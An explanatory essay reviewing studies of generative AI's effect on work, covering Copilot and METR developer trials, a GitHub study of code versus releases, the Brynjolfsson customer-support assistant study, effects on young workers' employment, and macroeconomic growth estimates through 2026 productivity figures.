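Sida Peng and Mert Demirer, who both worked on the first Copilot experiment, later helped to study the tool in ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, analysed trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, each of which gave Copilot to a random selection of its developers first. The paper measured completed tasks by counting pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit to be added to shared code. Across 4,867 developers, Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with a standard error of 10.3 points, which implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent.

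These trials are much better evidence about programming jobs than a test of writing one small server, but they have flaws. The companies ran them for their own purposes and did not register them in advance. Microsoft gave the comparison group Copilot earlier than planned because some teams asked for it. Cui and colleagues excluded an earlier Accenture trial from the combined figure. Accenture had abandoned that trial after laying off 42 percent of the participants. It showed a 39 percent fall in completed tasks, with a standard error of 37 points, so the result is compatible with either a large loss or a sizeable gain.

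METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got a negative result in 2025 that was harder to dismiss. Sixteen experienced developers of open-source software listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had the opposite impression. They overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points on average. (Peng's freelancers had guessed too low, at 35 percent.)

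The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. The freelancers were writing a small program from scratch, whereas METR's volunteers were changing large projects they already knew well, so a model could help them less and was more likely to make mistakes.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI among the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4 percent less among the new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the data unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR also found that 30 to 50 percent of participants were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take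 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI helped most, and METR thought the true gain was likely larger than the estimates.

People report larger gains when asked directly. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Part of the difference may come from tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick, such as building an elaborate dashboard of little use. METR's staff, who knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of value.

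In November 2026 METR tried to avoid the refusals by giving everyone AI. In the pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares one model with another, so it does not measure how much either improves on working alone. The pilot also returns to a single set task, so its results have the same problem of generalising as those of Peng and colleagues.

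### More code than software

Demirer's latest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang 2026), tracked both code and finished software from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or recorded changes to a project, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. Releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30 percent.

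The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. With equal weights on code C and human effort H, chosen here only for illustration, the standard formula gives

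output = (½C^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3).

If C and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent, because the first term shrinks to zero and the second does not change.

Developers in this study chose when to adopt a tool, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI. They could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

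Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 companies. Coding assistants and agents both made programmers more productive at writing code, but output rose by less. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision.

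## An AI assistant in use at a customer-support centre

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an AI assistant used by agents who were answering real customers' questions. The agents worked for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small and medium-sized US firms. About 5,000 of them gave technical support by text chat, most from offices in the Philippines. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, and agents spent much of that time finding out what was wrong.

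The assistant used one of OpenAI's GPT models. The company that sold the assistant, which worked with the researchers on the study, had trained the model further on past support chats. Labels on the chats showed whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the employer considered the agent a top performer. During a chat, the assistant displayed suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent could see the suggestions, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them.

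Most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT came out. The results are therefore for an older model than the one Noy and Zhang tested.

### Comparing agents with and without the tool

The company could not introduce the assistant everywhere at once because agents first had to attend a three-hour online training session, only two people ran these sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers chose when each agent attended, and tried to send teammates to different sessions so that customers would not face long waits. In October 2020 about 5 percent of the agents in an average team had access, and by January 2021 about 70 percent did. A staggered rollout like this lets researchers compare workers who have a tool with those still waiting for it.

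Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour, against 1.7 for agents who never got it, but comparing these figures directly would be misleading because the first group was already resolving 2.0 before the assistant arrived. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by subtracting the change among workers without the tool from the change among workers who received it. If, for example, agents who get the assistant go from 2.0 issues an hour to 2.5, while those still waiting go from 1.8 to 2.0 over the same months because they are gaining experience, the estimated effect of the assistant is 0.5 minus 0.2, or 0.3 issues an hour. That is 15 percent of the first group's starting rate of 2.0.

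Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this comparison for thousands of agents and many starting dates at once, with a regression of the form

issues per hour = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of experience + β × access + error.

Access is 1 once an agent has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the effect of having it. The estimate of β was 0.30 issues an hour, a gain of 15 percent over the average of 1.97 before the tool. Without the terms for each agent's usual level and experience, the estimate was 0.47, or 24 percent.

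The method relies on parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had received the tool. That would be false if managers had given early access to agents who were about to improve anyway. To check this, the researchers used the date when the first person in an agent's team got access, since a manager's opinion of one agent is less likely to affect when a whole team starts. The estimated effect was then larger, at 0.55 issues an hour.

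The company had also run a small randomised pilot in August 2020, and the 22 agents who received the tool improved by a similar amount to the main sample. But the researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, so they compared the 22 with other colleagues, which loses most of the advantage of randomising.

### From 14 percent to 15 percent

In the 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the assistant raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent for novice and low-skilled agents, with minimal effect on experienced and highly skilled ones. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, they reported gains of 15 percent on average and about 30 percent for less experienced and less skilled agents.

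Agents often handle several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have made this easier. The average chat became 8.5 percent shorter, and agents handled 15 percent more chats per hour. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction scores hardly changed on average.

The gains varied widely between agents. The researchers ranked agents by speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction before they got the tool. With it, the bottom fifth resolved 36 percent more issues an hour, while the top fifth showed no gain. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 issues an hour, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

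The best agents also solved a slightly smaller share of problems and received slightly lower satisfaction scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations distracted these agents, or that they accepted an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. This could become a bigger problem later because the company trains the model on its best agents' chats. If those agents increasingly send what the model recommends, later versions will have fewer good new answers to learn from.

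### What weaker agents learned

Support work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which skilled people use but have not written down. Top agents, for example, often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but avoids wasting time on the wrong problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that the model learned such patterns from strong agents' chats and passed them on to weaker agents through its suggestions.

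Agents followed 38 percent of the suggestions on average. Productivity rose almost 25 percent among the fifth of agents who followed them most closely in their first month, and 10 percent among the fifth who followed them least. This fits the argument, but agents who found the suggestions useful also had more reason to follow them. Agents who were initially reluctant followed more suggestions over the months, which is stronger evidence.

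The researchers also measured how similar the agents' messages were, using a program that turns text into numbers representing its meaning. A score of 1 means two texts have the same meaning, and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity between strong and weak agents' chats rose from 0.55 without the assistant to 0.61 with it, mostly because the weaker agents changed how they wrote. That is a sizeable change, since even a strong agent's own chats from before and after the rollout had a similarity of only 0.67. But agents could copy suggestions word for word, so their messages would have become more alike even if nobody had learned anything.

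Software outages offered a better test, because agents then had to write every reply themselves. Agents who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster during an outage than they had been before they got it. After three months they were faster, and the improvement came from those who had followed the suggestions closely. This is decent evidence of learning, but only in speed, because the researchers did not know which chats had ended in a solution. The estimates are also imprecise. They imply that chats became 15 to 25 percent shorter during outages but only 10 to 15 percent shorter when the assistant was working. Agents are unlikely to have done better without the tool, so the outages probably coincided with easier chats.

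The abstract's claim about tacit knowledge weakened over time. In April 2023 it described the model as spreading "the potentially tacit knowledge of more able workers", but by November that year the phrase was "best practices". The abstract of the November 2024 revision instead mentions learning and more fluent English. Fluency improved most among agents in the Philippines, and this may account for part of the gain. The agents seem to have learned something, but it is less clear that they learned the unwritten skills of their best colleagues.

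### The April post and Cowen's other statements

Marginal Revolution's April 2023 post reproduced the original abstract by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and named the source, without comment. Cowen had written about who would gain from AI before the study came out. In a 2022 column, *Artificial Intelligence Could Be a Great Equalizer*, he argued that more AI would not necessarily mean fewer jobs, since automation had always created jobs as well as destroying them. In *Who Will Be AI's First Billionaire?*, published in February, Cowen (2023) predicted that the technology's pioneers would not get especially rich relative to how much it changed the world, which he thought would be good for consumers.

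In a Bloomberg column quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *practicing my handwriting in 1439*, Cowen warned that AI might severely limit the status and earnings of people who work with words. He reasoned that good writing would become a less valuable skill because AI could improve almost any text. That would reduce inequality by bringing down people near the top rather than by helping novices catch up.

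### Whether AI narrows inequality

The customer-support study soon became part of a hopeful argument about inequality. Earlier computer technology had mostly benefited educated workers, but Fortune (2023) reported "emerging evidence" that generative AI might do the opposite. Fortune relied on a summary by the blogger Noah Smith, who noted on Noahpinion that the writing and Copilot experiments had also found larger gains for weaker workers. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) cited the economist David Autor's suggestion that AI could help rebuild the middle class by raising the value of what its members produce.

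Not every study finds that weaker workers gain most. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review that the economist Alex Imas updates as new research appears, describes an experiment that gave Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser. The average effect on revenue and profit was indistinguishable from zero. Businesses that had been doing well improved by roughly 15 percent, while those that had been doing badly did 8 to 10 percent worse. An owner has to decide which advice to follow and how to carry it out, whereas a support agent only has to judge a suggested reply.

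A smaller gap in performance does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual wages or on whom the company hired. Managers told them that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay, so weaker agents may have earned more at first. But the company could have responded by raising its targets or hiring fewer agents.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu showed theoretically that inequality can increase even when AI makes low-skilled workers better at some of their tasks, if it does not also create new tasks for them. For example, if customers bring a support centre 2,000 problems an hour and each agent resolves 2, the centre needs 1,000 agents. If AI raises this to 2.3 and the number of problems stays the same, the centre needs only 870. The other 130 agents have to compete for work elsewhere,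 which may push down wages for people with similar skills. If better support attracted many more customers, the centre might need more agents instead.

Workers also have to use AI to benefit from it. Manning (2024), in *AI's impact on income inequality in the US*, judged that skilled, well-paid workers were the most likely to gain in the short term. Imas cites data showing that use of Anthropic's models is concentrated among middle- and upper-wage office workers, and a survey in which managers used AI almost twice as often as front-line staff. AI could therefore narrow gaps within occupations while widening gaps between them.

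Brynjolfsson later co-wrote *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which provided some of the most discussed evidence on who loses from AI. The paper used ADP payroll records for millions of US workers. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other young workers, while employment of experienced workers had held steady. ADP Research named customer support as one of the affected occupations. Cowen linked to a thread by one of the paper's authors about the study (New Savanna, 2025).

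The latest revision, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), covers the period to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of young workers has fallen by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and risen by about 10 percent in the rest. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the groups now have about 89 and 110, a gap of 19 percent. The first version, in August 2025, reported a gap of 13 percent, but its measure adjusted for changes at each firm. On the new measure, the gap was 15 percent then, so it has widened by four percentage points in about a year.

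The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no sign of widespread job losses. They stress that their figures are descriptive and do not establish how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. It is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT.

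Imas thinks 2022 is too early for AI to have affected jobs, because the models were not good enough, but he expects the payroll finding to hold from about 2024. He also reports a Danish study that followed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI until the end of 2024. It found that chatbots had essentially no effect on pay or hours and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent, even for people early in their careers. Danish employers may differ from American ones, and the study ended before coding agents became common.

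The payroll and customer-support studies seem to conflict on whether AI can reproduce tacit knowledge. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the payroll study's latest revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest that AI is best at reproducing knowledge that people have already written down, which would explain why experienced workers are safer. Nobody had put the support agents' skills in a manual, but the company had a record of every chat. A model can learn from such records, and it has much less to learn from when people work face to face. If this explains the difference, experience will protect older workers less as employers record more of what they do.

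The two studies are easier to reconcile on hiring. An assistant that brings new agents up to speed in two months makes each one more valuable, but it also lets the company manage with fewer of them. In the payroll data, the second effect appears to have been stronger for young Americans in jobs exposed to AI. The customer-support study showed a narrower gap in performance among people who already had the job, which doesn't mean that AI narrows inequality in general.

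### From one support centre to national growth

In May 2023, Baily and colleagues cited the customer-support result as evidence that AI's benefits carried over from set tasks to real workplaces. They then used Hulten's theorem to estimate how such gains could affect the whole economy. Under the theorem, if markets are competitive, a productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total output by roughly the gain multiplied by that part's share of the economy. If AI made cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and their work accounted for 60 percent of the economy, output would rise by 0.30 × 0.60 = 18 percent over a decade or two.

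They expected faster innovation to contribute more in the long run. If productivity normally grew by 2 percent a year and AI made the people responsible for that growth 20 percent more productive, the rate would rise to 2.4 percent. After ten years the economy would be about 4 percent larger than otherwise, and the difference would keep growing.

Acemoglu used a version of the same theorem and got a far smaller answer. The formula is

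gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu's 2024 draft estimated that total factor productivity would rise by no more than 0.71 percent over ten years, and the published version lowered this to 0.66 percent. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. Acemoglu thought even this estimate might be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn. Harder tasks depend more on context and often have no clear measure of success, unlike a support chat, which ends with the problem solved or unsolved.

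Most of the disagreement is about how much work AI will affect. With a cost saving of 14 percent, Acemoglu's formula gives 0.71 percent if AI affects about 5 percent of all tasks, weighted by their value, and 8.4 percent with the 60 percent share that Baily and colleagues assumed. The customer-support study helps estimate the size of the saving, but not how many other jobs have clear questions, quick feedback and thousands of recorded examples.

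Marginal Revolution's post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objected to Acemoglu's draft that "the method is misleading altogether". The blog gave three main reasons. AI would drive the least productive firms out of business, which would raise average productivity even if the remaining firms did not change. It would also create new goods, such as chatbots that people use for fun, whereas Acemoglu's main model has only one good. Finally, Acemoglu had excluded gains from better science because they might take more than ten years. The blog considered a rise of 0.71 percentage points plausible, apparently meaning each year, which would be about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

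These are good objections to treating 0.7 percent as a ceiling, but they do not provide a better estimate, because nobody knows how valuable the new goods and discoveries will be. The first calculation by Baily and colleagues omits them too. Cowen also argued in a Bloomberg column that AI's contribution to growth is limited, because the output of industries that use AI will become cheap and so make up a smaller part of GDP. Industries that are slow to adopt AI will then make up more of the economy, which he argued makes further growth harder.

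### The productivity figures for 2026

Imas originally wrote that the gains in individual studies had not yet appeared in national statistics. He changed his mind in March 2026, after the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of hours worked between spring 2024 and autumn 2025. The bureau left output unchanged, so output per hour had grown faster than it first thought. Jason Furman, an economist who had been sceptical, calculated that productivity had risen by 2.8 percent over the year to the end of 2025, and agreed with Brynjolfsson that AI might be contributing.

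Growth has since looked a little weaker. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported an official figure of 2.5 percent for the same year, apparently after a further revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026) and its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which covers the year to the third quarter, show growth slowing further. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher number because it reports growth in that one quarter as an annual rate, and quarterly rates vary too much to indicate a trend.

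Even 2.1 percent is well above the average of 1.4 percent that Brynjolfsson gave for the past decade. But Furman calculates that productivity has grown an average of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the improvement. Evidence from firms is also mixed. Imas cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which about 70 percent of firms used AI but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Another study, of more than 12,000 European firms, estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 percent.

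Brynjolfsson and Li had warned that the gains might take time to appear, because firms first have to retrain staff and reorganise work. This takes money and hours but produces little measured output, so measured productivity can stagnate or even fall before it rises, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. The J-curve is a reasonable account of what happened with earlier technologies, but it makes the optimistic forecast hard to test, since both weak and strong growth are compatible with it.

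The pessimistic forecast is also hard to test because the predicted effect is so small. Acemoglu's 0.71 percent, spread over ten years, comes to about 0.07 percentage points a year. The gap between Furman's 2.8 percent and the later 2.5 percent is four times as large, so the effect Acemoglu predicts would be indistinguishable from revisions to the data. The 18 percent from Baily and colleagues would add about 1.7 points a year if it arrived within a decade, and the figures for 2026 show no acceleration on that scale.
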